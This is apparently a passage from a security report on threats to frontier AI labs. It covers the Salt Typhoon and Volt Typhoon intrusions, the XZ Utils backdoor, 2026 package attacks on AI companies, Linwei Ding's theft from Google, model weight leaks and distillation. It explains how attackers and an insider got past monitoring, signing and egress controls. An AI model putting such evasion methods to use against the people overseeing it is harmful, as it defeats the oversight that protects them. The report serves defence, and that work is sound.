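The joint advisory (CISA 2025) draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025. The agencies write that the hackers have had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that nobody has yet seen them use a zero-day. The advisory lists the Cisco flaw from 2018, two more in Cisco's software from 2023, one in Palo Alto's firewalls, and the Ivanti command flaw that MITRE's attackers had used.

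The hackers got into some devices without exploiting a software flaw. They routinely logged in to routers where an account's username and password were both "cisco". Many devices also accepted the well-known default passwords for the protocol that administrators use to manage network equipment remotely. Other routers stored passwords in their settings file in an old encoding that is easy to reverse, so anyone with a copy of the file could recover the passwords.

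The hackers could use one router to collect the credentials for others. They turned on its built-in function for recording traffic and captured administrators' logins passing through it. They needed little malicious software, because a router can already copy traffic, build tunnels and create accounts. The table lists some of their changes alongside the checks that the NSA and its partners recommend.

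| What the hackers changed | What they gained | What defenders should check |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of addresses allowed to connect | A way past the router's filters | Current settings against the last authorised version |
| New accounts and remote-login services on unusual ports | Several ways back in | Every local account; management services in unexpected places |
| Recording or mirroring of traffic | Administrators' logins and customers' data | An alert whenever recording or mirroring starts |
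| Tunnels to other networks | A hidden route for commands and stolen data | Every tunnel that crosses the boundary between two providers |
| Programs in a small container on the router | A workspace that few people monitor | Whether each container is expected and authorised |
| Logs erased or logging switched off | Fewer traces | Signs of clearing; logs that stop arriving at the central server |

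The finding about zero-days is uncertain because, in many cases, investigators do not know how an intrusion began. The agencies call this a "critical information gap", and erased logs make it harder to fill. The advisory also covers intrusions that only partly overlap with those the industry calls Salt Typhoon, and it does not establish which flaw let the hackers into which American carrier. Still, if a flaw from 2018 and a default password are enough, the hackers have little reason to use a zero-day.

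A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, which attackers could compromise from anywhere in the world, partly through the trusted links between carriers in different countries. CISA kept the report from the public for four years, until it came out through a lawsuit in November 2026. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner had demanded its release a year earlier, as MeriTalk's *Senators Slam CISA for Hiding ‘Shocking’ Telecom Security Report* describes. Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards before the hacks. He may be right, but the carriers could have learned of the Cisco flaw from 2018 and changed a default password without the report.

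### Proving that an intruder has gone

The agencies advise companies that find such an intruder against acting too soon. These hackers usually maintain several ways in, and they break into mail servers and administrators' computers to watch for signs of discovery. If defenders close one entry, the hackers learn of the investigation and switch to another. They may also hide better in other companies' networks. Defenders may therefore need to work out the full extent of the access first, keep their plans off the compromised systems, and then remove all of the hackers' access at once, although the spying continues while they prepare.

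T-Mobile suffered comparatively little damage because it caught the intrusion early. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief, Jeff Simon, and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. This certainly ended access through that system, but did not show whether other systems were compromised. A telephone company cannot take its whole network offline to investigate, as MITRE could with NERVE, so it has to search one router after another while the network is running.

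Proving that the search is complete is even harder. The hackers erased logs, and some of their techniques made their activity appear to come from a local address, so a log without suspicious entries is weak evidence that they are gone. The agencies recommend comparing each device's firmware (its built-in software), both in storage and in memory, with the manufacturer's original. Even a perfect match shows only the condition of one device at one time, and the hackers can return through a connected company that has not cleaned its own equipment.

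In cases discovered later, Kutscher reports that attackers using BRICKSTORM, the backdoor family found at MITRE, went undetected for nearly 400 days. CISA, the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security were still publishing new analysis of the backdoor in December 2025, almost two years after the attackers had installed it in NERVE.

In March 2026 the security firm Rapid7 described another backdoor, BPFdoor, which it found in telecom networks and attributes to a China-linked group called Red Menshen. BPFdoor sits in the core of the operating system, inspects passing traffic and stays inactive until a specially prepared packet arrives. Most backdoors either listen for a connection or contact their operators, and defenders can look for both, but BPFdoor does neither, which would explain why an ordinary search finds nothing. TelecomTV's *Telcos targeted by threat actor ‘sleeper cells’*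 notes that Rapid7 named no affected company. Rapid7 sells security services, so its talk of "sleeper cells" calls for some caution.

Attackers also replace the equipment they work from. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that American officials suspect of preparing to disrupt infrastructure, routed its attacks through hacked home and office routers until the FBI disrupted that network in December 2023. According to DiMolfetta's *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (2026), the group was already building another network, which it used for about three years. Researchers at Lumen, one of the carriers that Salt Typhoon targeted, watched Volt Typhoon put together a new chain of hacked devices in less than two minutes and remove its tools after each session, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network*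 (2026). The group changes its addresses every day, so blocking those from a past attack does little to stop it.

Even the American government has had trouble removing Chinese companies whose presence it knew about. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation found three state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States, years after regulators had denied or revoked their permission to operate. The network of one of them, China Mobile, appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns* adds that the investigators do not accuse the company's employees of taking part. Traffic crosses many networks, so the route alone is weak evidence against China Mobile.

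### Patching, monitoring and separation

Prompt patching would have closed the flaws on the agencies' list, but it could not have kept the attackers out of MITRE, because the Ivanti flaw they used in December 2023 was not yet public. It was disclosed a few weeks later, and Chinese hackers went on using it against anyone who had not installed the fix. For routers and gateways, then, the days after a flaw becomes public matter most. MITRE's experience also shows that when a zero-day in an edge device is disclosed, the owner should assume that someone has already used it, search the network behind the device, and replace every credential that passed through it.

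Chinese groups can also exploit flaws that have no patch yet. Lumen's researchers confirmed that Volt Typhoon used at least four of these zero-days, mainly in the systems companies use to manage their network equipment. Perfect patching would protect a carrier from attacks on known flaws, but attackers might then turn to zero-days. Patching is still worthwhile because each zero-day takes resources to obtain and may stop working once a defender notices it.

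Monitoring failed in both cases for much the same reason. The intruders worked on equipment without endpoint monitoring and used legitimate accounts and functions, so a virus scanner had little to detect. All the remedies depend on an independent record of what should be there, such as the hypervisor's own list of machines, an authorised copy of a router's settings, or logs on another server. The State Department caught Storm-0558 in a similar way. Such checks are inexpensive, but somebody has to run them regularly and investigate any differences.

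Monitoring the volume of outgoing data is less reliable at the edge of a busy network. The agencies found that the hackers hid stolen data in the traffic at heavily used points, where a small increase went unnoticed. A frontier lab that serves millions of customers has such points too, so it would have a better chance of spotting the transfer of its weights on a quiet internal network, where any large movement of data is unusual.

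Keeping NERVE separate from the main corporate network limited MITRE's losses, since the attackers apparently never got from one to the other. Separation within NERVE failed because the attackers controlled the layer that created the virtual machines and connected them to the networks. Carriers can't separate their networks as fully, because their business is to connect them. The hackers who broke into the carriers used private links between providers, and between providers and customers, to move from one network to another. A carrier can at least keep its router controls on a separate network that nobody can reach from the internet.

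An AI company's position is closer to MITRE's, because the company can put its weights on a network that few other machines need to reach, even if it does not isolate that network completely. But the network's boundary has to include the hypervisors and the consoles that manage them. If an administrator can run those from an ordinary office laptop, an intruder who takes over the laptop can get to the weights without attacking the servers that hold them.

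## The XZ Utils backdoor: an attack through trusted software

MITRE's attackers exploited programming mistakes in Ivanti's software. In early 2024 somebody deliberately planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software, hardware or a supplier that the target trusts. Victims install the malicious code in an ordinary update, so patching promptly exposes them sooner.

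### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008 and then maintained the software for years without pay. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened next from mailing lists and records of code changes. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement. More improvements followed, and they look harmless even in hindsight.

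In April 2022 someone using the name "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four contributions. In May a "Dennis Ens" joined in. Collin answered that XZ was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested handing part of the project to someone else. Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes.

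By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer". By December Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. They added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and released it the next day in version 5.6.0. When testing tools at the Linux company Red Hat reported errors in early March, Jia Tan published a false explanation and then a corrected backdoor in version 5.6.1. They also pressed Fedora and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, to adopt the new releases. Another apparently fake persona, "Hans Jansen", pressed Debian to do the same.

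### From compression to remote login

Administrators usually control Linux servers remotely through the program OpenSSH, which does not itself need XZ. However, Debian, Fedora and several other distributions (the projects that assemble and update versions of Linux) had modified OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs. To do this, the modified version loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded XZ's library.

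A library is ready-made code that a program loads into its own memory and runs with the program's full rights. XZ's library could therefore interfere with OpenSSH's check on who was logging in. According to Cox's timeline, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on a server without logging in. Schneier (2024) notes in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that nobody saw the backdoor in use, so what the attacker planned to run is unknown.

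Jia Tan hid the backdoor in two places. Most of it was in files that looked like test data, which programmers use to check that the software handles unusual or damaged input. Reviewers cannot read such files as they read code. The instruction that extracted the hidden code was only in the release archives, which distributions download and compile, and never in the public repository, where people read the source and follow changes to it. Release archives normally contain some files that the repository lacks, so one more did not look suspicious. Tukaani (2024), Collin's project site, confirms that Jia Tan signed both archives. The signatures were genuine, so checking them would have found nothing wrong.

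Few important systems received the backdoor. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that it reached Debian's development versions, the beta of Fedora 40, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated distribution. Arch Linux also distributed the new release, but its OpenSSH did not load the library. Debian rebuilt the machines it uses to compile software, in case the malicious code had spread to them. Collin published clean versions on 29 May 2024.

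### A delay of half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a Debian test machine were using a lot of processor time. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected Debian's copy of XZ, then found that XZ's own releases contained a backdoor. He warned Debian on 28 March 2024 and the public a day later, almost five weeks after version 5.6.0 came out.

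Luck played a large part in the discovery. The delay Freund noticed came from a slow step in the hidden code, which a more careful programmer might have avoided, and Freund was not a security researcher. No distribution or security company had raised the alarm. It was not all luck, though. Freund could trace the problem because the software was open to inspection, and Red Hat's tools had picked up errors more than three weeks earlier. Somebody else might have investigated those errors, but Jia Tan was working to make them disappear.

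The XZ Utils case is poor evidence that public scrutiny catches such backdoors, because this one was discovered through a delay that a faster backdoor would not have noticeably caused. Nobody can count the backdoors that remain hidden, and one failed attempt does not show that successful ones are common. A company with something very valuable to protect would be sensible to assume that some trusted component may be hostile and to limit what it could do.

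### Why some suspect a state

Jia Tan's identity was still publicly unknown in July 2026, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in ‘Half a Second’*. Observers suspect a state because the operation took years of preparation, used other false identities for support, showed technical skill, and brought no quick profit. Akamai's *Alles, was Sie über die XZ Utils Backdoor wissen müssen* notes that state-backed groups usually run such long operations, but says a firm attribution is not possible. The Grugq, a pseudonymous security researcher, suspects Russia's SVR, the service behind the Midnight Blizzard intrusion.

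Little evidence links the attack to any particular country. Alejandro Colomar looked for clues in the timestamps of Jia Tan's changes but then found a mistake in his own analysis, which he acknowledged in an exchange with Bachmeyer (2024), *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*. The length of the preparation is also inconclusive. It took more than two years, longer than the one year RAND allows for an OC4 operation, but a single skilled programmer could perhaps have done the work part-time.

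### Poisoned packages at AI companies

A server that runs a model holds the weights in its memory, along with open-source software for tasks such as networking and calculation. If the program that uses the weights loads a malicious library, the library can read them, just as the backdoored XZ library could interfere with logins. Encrypting the stored weights does not prevent this, because the program has to decrypt them before use, and neither does confidential computing if the library runs inside the protected area. The attacker would still have to get terabytes of data out of the lab's network.

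No attack of this kind is publicly known to have reached a frontier lab's weights. In 2026, however, attackers got into several AI companies and their suppliers through packages, which are bundles of code that programmers share. Developers download packages automatically from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The Shai-Hulud worm, which first spread through npm in September 2025, steals credentials from whoever installs an infected package and can use them to infect the packages that person publishes.

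OpenAI published two notices, *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) and *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Mistral (2026), a French AI company, also published a notice on the TanStack attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) draws on the account of the makers of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI models. The table shows what the companies reported.

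| Company and date | Way in | Exposed | Not affected, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 31 March 2026 | Axios, a JavaScript library | A certificate for signing its Mac apps, probably not copied | User data, systems, intellectual property, published software |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages | Two employees' devices; some credentials from internal code repositories, which also held signing certificates | User data, production systems, intellectual property |
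| Mistral, 11–12 May 2026 | TanStack | One developer's device; infected versions of Mistral's own packages, online for about three hours | Its infrastructure |
| LiteLLM, 21 October 2026 | Stolen access tokens of three engineers | Its release system, which published an infected version | Earlier versions; business customers using its private registry |

A signing certificate shows a computer that an app comes from its stated maker, so a thief could use one to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates after both attacks. It hired an outside forensics firm and found no misuse, though this is the company's own account. OpenAI had sped up its rollout of protections after the first attack, but the two devices affected in May did not have them yet.

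The loss most relevant to AI research may have occurred at a supplier. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that these versions were online for about 40 minutes. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes LiteLLM as saying it believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. One victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported unconfirmed claims that the breach exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A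 lab can therefore lose algorithmic insights through a supplier's software without an intruder entering its own network.

The malicious LiteLLM code was also discovered partly by chance. Trend Micro says people noticed it because a bug in it crashed their machines. Detection was quicker in another case. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) reports that researchers caught an infected package from Tensorlake, whose platform runs AI agents, about 11 minutes after its publication on 8 October 2026.

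States are behind some of these attacks but have not been shown to be behind all of them. Google has linked the attack on the Axios library to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), published by the unrelated news outlet Axios. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August Amazon attributed the surge in attacks on open-source software to North Korean hackers. But SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* names a group called TeamPCP as the attacker in the TanStack case.

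### Which remedies would have caught XZ

Comparing reproducible builds from the XZ archive would not have exposed the backdoor. When builds are reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program, so a difference reveals tampering during compilation. In the XZ case, the tampering was already in the archive that distributions compiled, so two honest builds from it would have matched, backdoor included. Jia Tan's second contribution to XZ, in 2021, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

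Someone who closely compared the release archive with the public repository could have found the extra instruction. Distributions can also build directly from the repository, as Arch Linux began to do for XZ on the day of Freund's discovery. Building this way would have left out the instruction and disabled the backdoor. As a maintainer, Jia Tan could still have put the instruction in the repository, but other people would have been more likely to see it there.

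Software inventories, the component lists that MITRE's Clancy wants from manufacturers, would not have revealed the backdoor, because they would have listed a current version of XZ from its recognised maintainer. They help after a discovery, when a company needs to find every copy. In August 2025 researchers still found backdoored XZ in several Debian images (ready-to-run copies of the system) on a public download site, according to the encyclopaedia article *XZ Utils backdoor*. Debian had left them there as historical artefacts.

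Fewer dependencies (outside code that a program relies on) would have stopped this particular attack. OpenSSH did not need XZ's compression library, and distributions that had not linked OpenSSH to systemd were safe from this backdoor. On 29 February 2024 a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading XZ's automatically, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. The researcher Kevin Beaumont suspects that the proposal made Jia Tan hurry. An AI company can apply the same principle by removing unnecessary packages from the machines that handle model weights. Jia Tan could have chosen another library, but removing packages reduces the number an attacker can target.

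Isolated build systems compile software in closed-off environments so that an intruder elsewhere cannot alter the result. They would not have caught the XZ backdoor either, because the malicious code arrived with the source. They can contain the damage from code that runs during a build, which matters more for the attacks of 2026. In the Axios case, OpenAI's process for signing apps downloaded a new version of an outside package while it had access to the signing certificate. The process did not require a specific, checked version or a minimum age for new packages.

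Isolating a system protects it only as well as the controls on who can use it. After the March attack, LiteLLM moved to a new release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In October, attackers took over that release process with three engineers' accounts, using one to change the process and trigger a release, another to approve it and the third to delete records. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the theft of the GitHub tokens to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked. Requiring two people to approve a release does not help if an attacker controls both accounts.

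Build systems can also create new credentials. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that two infected releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents tried to obtain new access tokens from cloud services in November 2026. Replacing stored passwords would not cancel such tokens. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends an internal store of approved packages, temporary build machines that each run only one job, credentials that expire within an hour, and a block on connections to unapproved addresses.

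Waiting a few days before installing new versions would have avoided most of the malicious packages of 2026, which the registries removed within hours. It would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for almost five weeks, though the much longer testing periods of stable Linux versions did protect their users. Delaying every update also delays the fixes for ordinary flaws, and Mandiant's figures show how quickly attackers exploit these. A company that delays updates therefore needs an exception for urgent security patches, but an attacker who controls a trusted project can present a malicious release as one.

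## What has been stolen or leaked from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, committed the best-documented theft from a leading AI company. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems to a private account while forming ties with companies in China. His prosecution made an unusual amount of detail public. Most other losses are known only from anonymous sources or short company statements.

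### What Linwei Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His job was to make graphics processors work efficiently for machine learning, so he had legitimate access to documents about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he took trade secrets in seven categories. They covered:

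- the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Google designed for training and running AI models, including its instruction sets and internal specifications;
- the machines and larger systems that Google builds from TPUs, and the software that lets the chips communicate and divide up work;
- Google's systems of graphics processors;
- the software that coordinates thousands of chips so that they work as one supercomputer;
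- the SmartNIC, a network card with a Google-designed component that moves large amounts of data with little delay.

A company with enough money and engineers could have learned from these files how to build the computers that train a model like Google's Gemini, but nobody could have run Gemini with them, because they contained no model weights. In that respect the files resemble algorithmic insights. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the TPU technology as the part of Google that is "genuinely difficult to replicate".

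Accounts differ on how much was taken. The first U.S. Department of Justice *Indictment* (2024) gave more than 500 files, and the second more than 1,000. By June 2026 prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives more than 2,000 pages, but that figure apparently covers only documents containing the trade secrets in the charges.

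### How the files left Google's network

Ding opened internal documents on his work laptop, copied their contents into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection. This is likely because a PDF made from a note has neither the name nor the access history of the original document, so software that tracks protected files has little to identify it by. Traffic to Google's own cloud service would also be unlikely to stand out on Google's network.

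Google had more protection than most companies. The table lists the main controls in the indictment and how Ding got around them.

| Google's control | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| Sensitive documents open only to staff whose work required them | His work required many of them |
| Two-factor login and approved devices | He used his own account and his work laptop |
| Software that monitored and logged certain data transfers | He moved the text through notes and PDFs |
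| Entrance badges, with records that Google compared with login locations | He had a colleague scan his badge in California while he was in China |
| A signed statement that he had deleted all company files | He signed it and kept the files |

Restricting documents by job limits what any one employee can take, but Ding's own job covered much of this material. Two-factor login is meant to stop outsiders with stolen credentials, so it didn't stop Ding, who used his own. Only monitoring transfers could have caught the copying as it happened. But Ding copied fewer than four documents a day on average over almost a year, far too little to trigger an egress limit designed for terabytes of weights.

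### How Google found out

Ding first uploaded files on 21 May 2022, and Google discovered the copying on 29 December 2023, just over 19 months later. Google had a chance to discover these earlier uploads three weeks sooner, after it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December, while he was in China. On 8 December, Ding told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed the statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files.

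Google apparently accepted this. Ding then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, downloaded the stolen files to his own computer and resigned. Google discovered the theft only after learning that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his past network activity, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed the colleague scanning Ding's badge. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

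Google deserves the credit The Next Web gives it for detecting the December upload, but the main copying had ended seven months earlier. Google still had the records of that copying, which a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would not, and checking them on 8 December would have shown that Ding was lying. An employee caught sending files to a private account has often done it before, so a company should probably search his past activity before asking him to sign anything.

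### The Chinese companies and the court case

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Rongshu was a young company that planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on graphics processors. Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded another company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for coordinating large numbers of AI chips. A document he sent to its staff chat group referred to experience with Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

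In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Theft of trade secrets requires only that the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

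The prosecution's evidence of such an intention all dated from after the copying ended in spring 2023. That November, Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. He also applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. A company memo from December described plans to serve government agencies and universities. Prosecutors argued that Ding could have had the plan since May 2022, and that his download of the files in December was part of the same crime. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

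On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". But Chhabria saw no sign that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in that government, or that Ding's Chinese colleagues had ties to it.

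The theft convictions stand. Ding's lawyers had argued that the notes were for his own use, to help him remember his work. They also pointed out that prosecutors had no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after the upload, The Wire China reported. But in June Chhabria refused a new trial and found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

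On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, and each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

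The American government has continued to act against Ding's business partners. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first capital in return for shares. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment describes a signed agreement that gave a company affiliated with MiraclePlus a seven per cent stake in Zhisuan in return for investment, but the agreement does not prove that any money was paid.

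The case is therefore not evidence of a state operation, and RAND's scale would place Ding among the insiders at OC3. It should still worry frontier labs, because he had no known training in espionage, had no help beyond a colleague with his badge, and made careless mistakes, yet he took what he wanted for almost a year. A state that recruited an engineer in the same position would get the same access, and would presumably warn its recruit against mistakes like speaking at an investor conference, as Ding did.

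### The intruder in OpenAI's forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its AI systems from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. This account comes from two anonymous sources in a New York Times article, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

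OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at a company meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months after the staff did.

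Both reasons are weaker than they look. Companies usually have to report the theft of customer data, but a rival developer or a foreign state would have been more interested in the design discussions. The belief about the hacker may well have been right, but the basis for it is not public. Since nobody told the FBI, no outside investigator could compare the intrusion with others. A state-level attacker has good reason to look like a lone hobbyist, and the Russian group that broke into Microsoft later that year used home internet connections for much the same purpose.

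The intrusion also caused disagreement within the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, but that the real motive was political. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

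Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said that the company needed the best minds and that this "comes with some risks". Federal and California law forbid OpenAI from excluding employees because of their nationality, and policy researchers have warned that keeping out foreign talent would slow American AI research considerably. Screening by nationality would also be crude, because the great majority of the people it excluded would be no threat, and a foreign state can bribe or blackmail American citizens too.

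Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the newspaper that her company's latest models as of mid-2024 would "probably" not do great harm to society if someone else had them, though they might speed up a malicious actor's work later. Less than two years later, Anthropic was restricting access to a model because of the harm it could do if misused.

### LLaMA, Mistral and Mythos Preview

Weights of well-known models have also leaked without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on a public forum, so people who downloaded the file also shared it with others. In January 2024 a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

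RAND counts the Meta and Mistral leaks as one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model. The companies could ask websites to take down the files but could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. Both had given the weights to outsiders, any of whom could then leak them. The damage was limited because both companies later published the weights of other models. The leaks are weak evidence of how well a lab can guard weights that never leave its own servers, but a lab that gives copies to customers or partners faces the same problem.

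In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that contractors at one of its suppliers had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was restricting. According to Anthropic, they did not access the model's weights.

Intruders with access to a running model can query it, which is harmful enough if the model has dangerous skills. But the owner can still see in its records what they asked, and can cut off their access within minutes of discovering it. Neither is possible if the weights are stolen. As in the Mercor breach a few weeks earlier, the weak point was a supplier.

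### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. The LLaMA and Mistral weights leaked after the files had gone to people who were allowed to have them, so neither leak counts as theft if theft means that an intruder took the weights from a system without permission.

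This record is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner has to notice the transfer itself. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's copying, even though it had records of it. A company that notices a theft may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the breach of its forum. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to reveal that it stole a model, because it can run the model on its own computers for its own analysts.

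The lack of publicly known thefts of leading models is better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states, because criminals would probably sell the weights, publish them or demand a ransom. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading model at 20 per cent and thinks nine in ten such thefts would stay secret. The absence of any public case should lower that estimate only to about 18 per cent. If only two in ten criminal thefts would stay secret, the same starting estimate for criminals should fall to about 5 per cent.

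There are also reasons to doubt that a model has been stolen. Terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed, serving a stolen model to many users requires expensive computers, and secrets shared among many people tend to come out eventually. A company that sold access to a stolen model would risk being caught, because the original developer could recognize the model's typical phrasing and errors. These obstacles make an undiscovered theft less likely, but an intelligence service could still have stolen a model and kept it for its own use.

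### Distillation

Someone who wants a model's abilities may not need to steal anything from its owner's network. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, copies some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer sends a large number of questions and tasks to the stronger model through its ordinary commercial service, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use, often through accounts under false names.

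| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The complete model | An imitation of the abilities that the questions covered |
| What the copier still needs | Computers to run it | A capable model of its own, computers to train it, and many accounts |
| Where it happens | Inside the owner's protected systems | Through the service that the owner sells |
| What the owner can do | Prevent it; nothing afterwards | Block accounts, limit use, hide part of the output |

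Egress limits do not help against distillation, because it uses the answers that customers pay to receive. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. If an exchange averaged a thousand tokens, they would all take up less than 100 gigabytes, far less than the weights of a frontier model.

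The White House has since accused China of distillation on an "industrial" scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. China rejects the broader charge that it owes its progress to theft. Its commerce ministry responded to the sanctions in the Ding case by attributing the country's AI development to long-term research and investment, and said its achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Outsiders will find the American allegations hard to check. A company can see which accounts sent which questions but not how the answers were used, and accusers keep private most of the evidence linking accounts to foreign developers.

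Distillation may make stealing weights less attractive. It is cheap and carries little risk of prosecution abroad, and a developer that can get most of a model's usefulness through a paid account has less reason to attempt a long intrusion that might fail. According to the New York Times, Chinese developers were already close to the leading American ones in 2024. A company that is only slightly behind gains less from stealing a model, because its own next release may match it.

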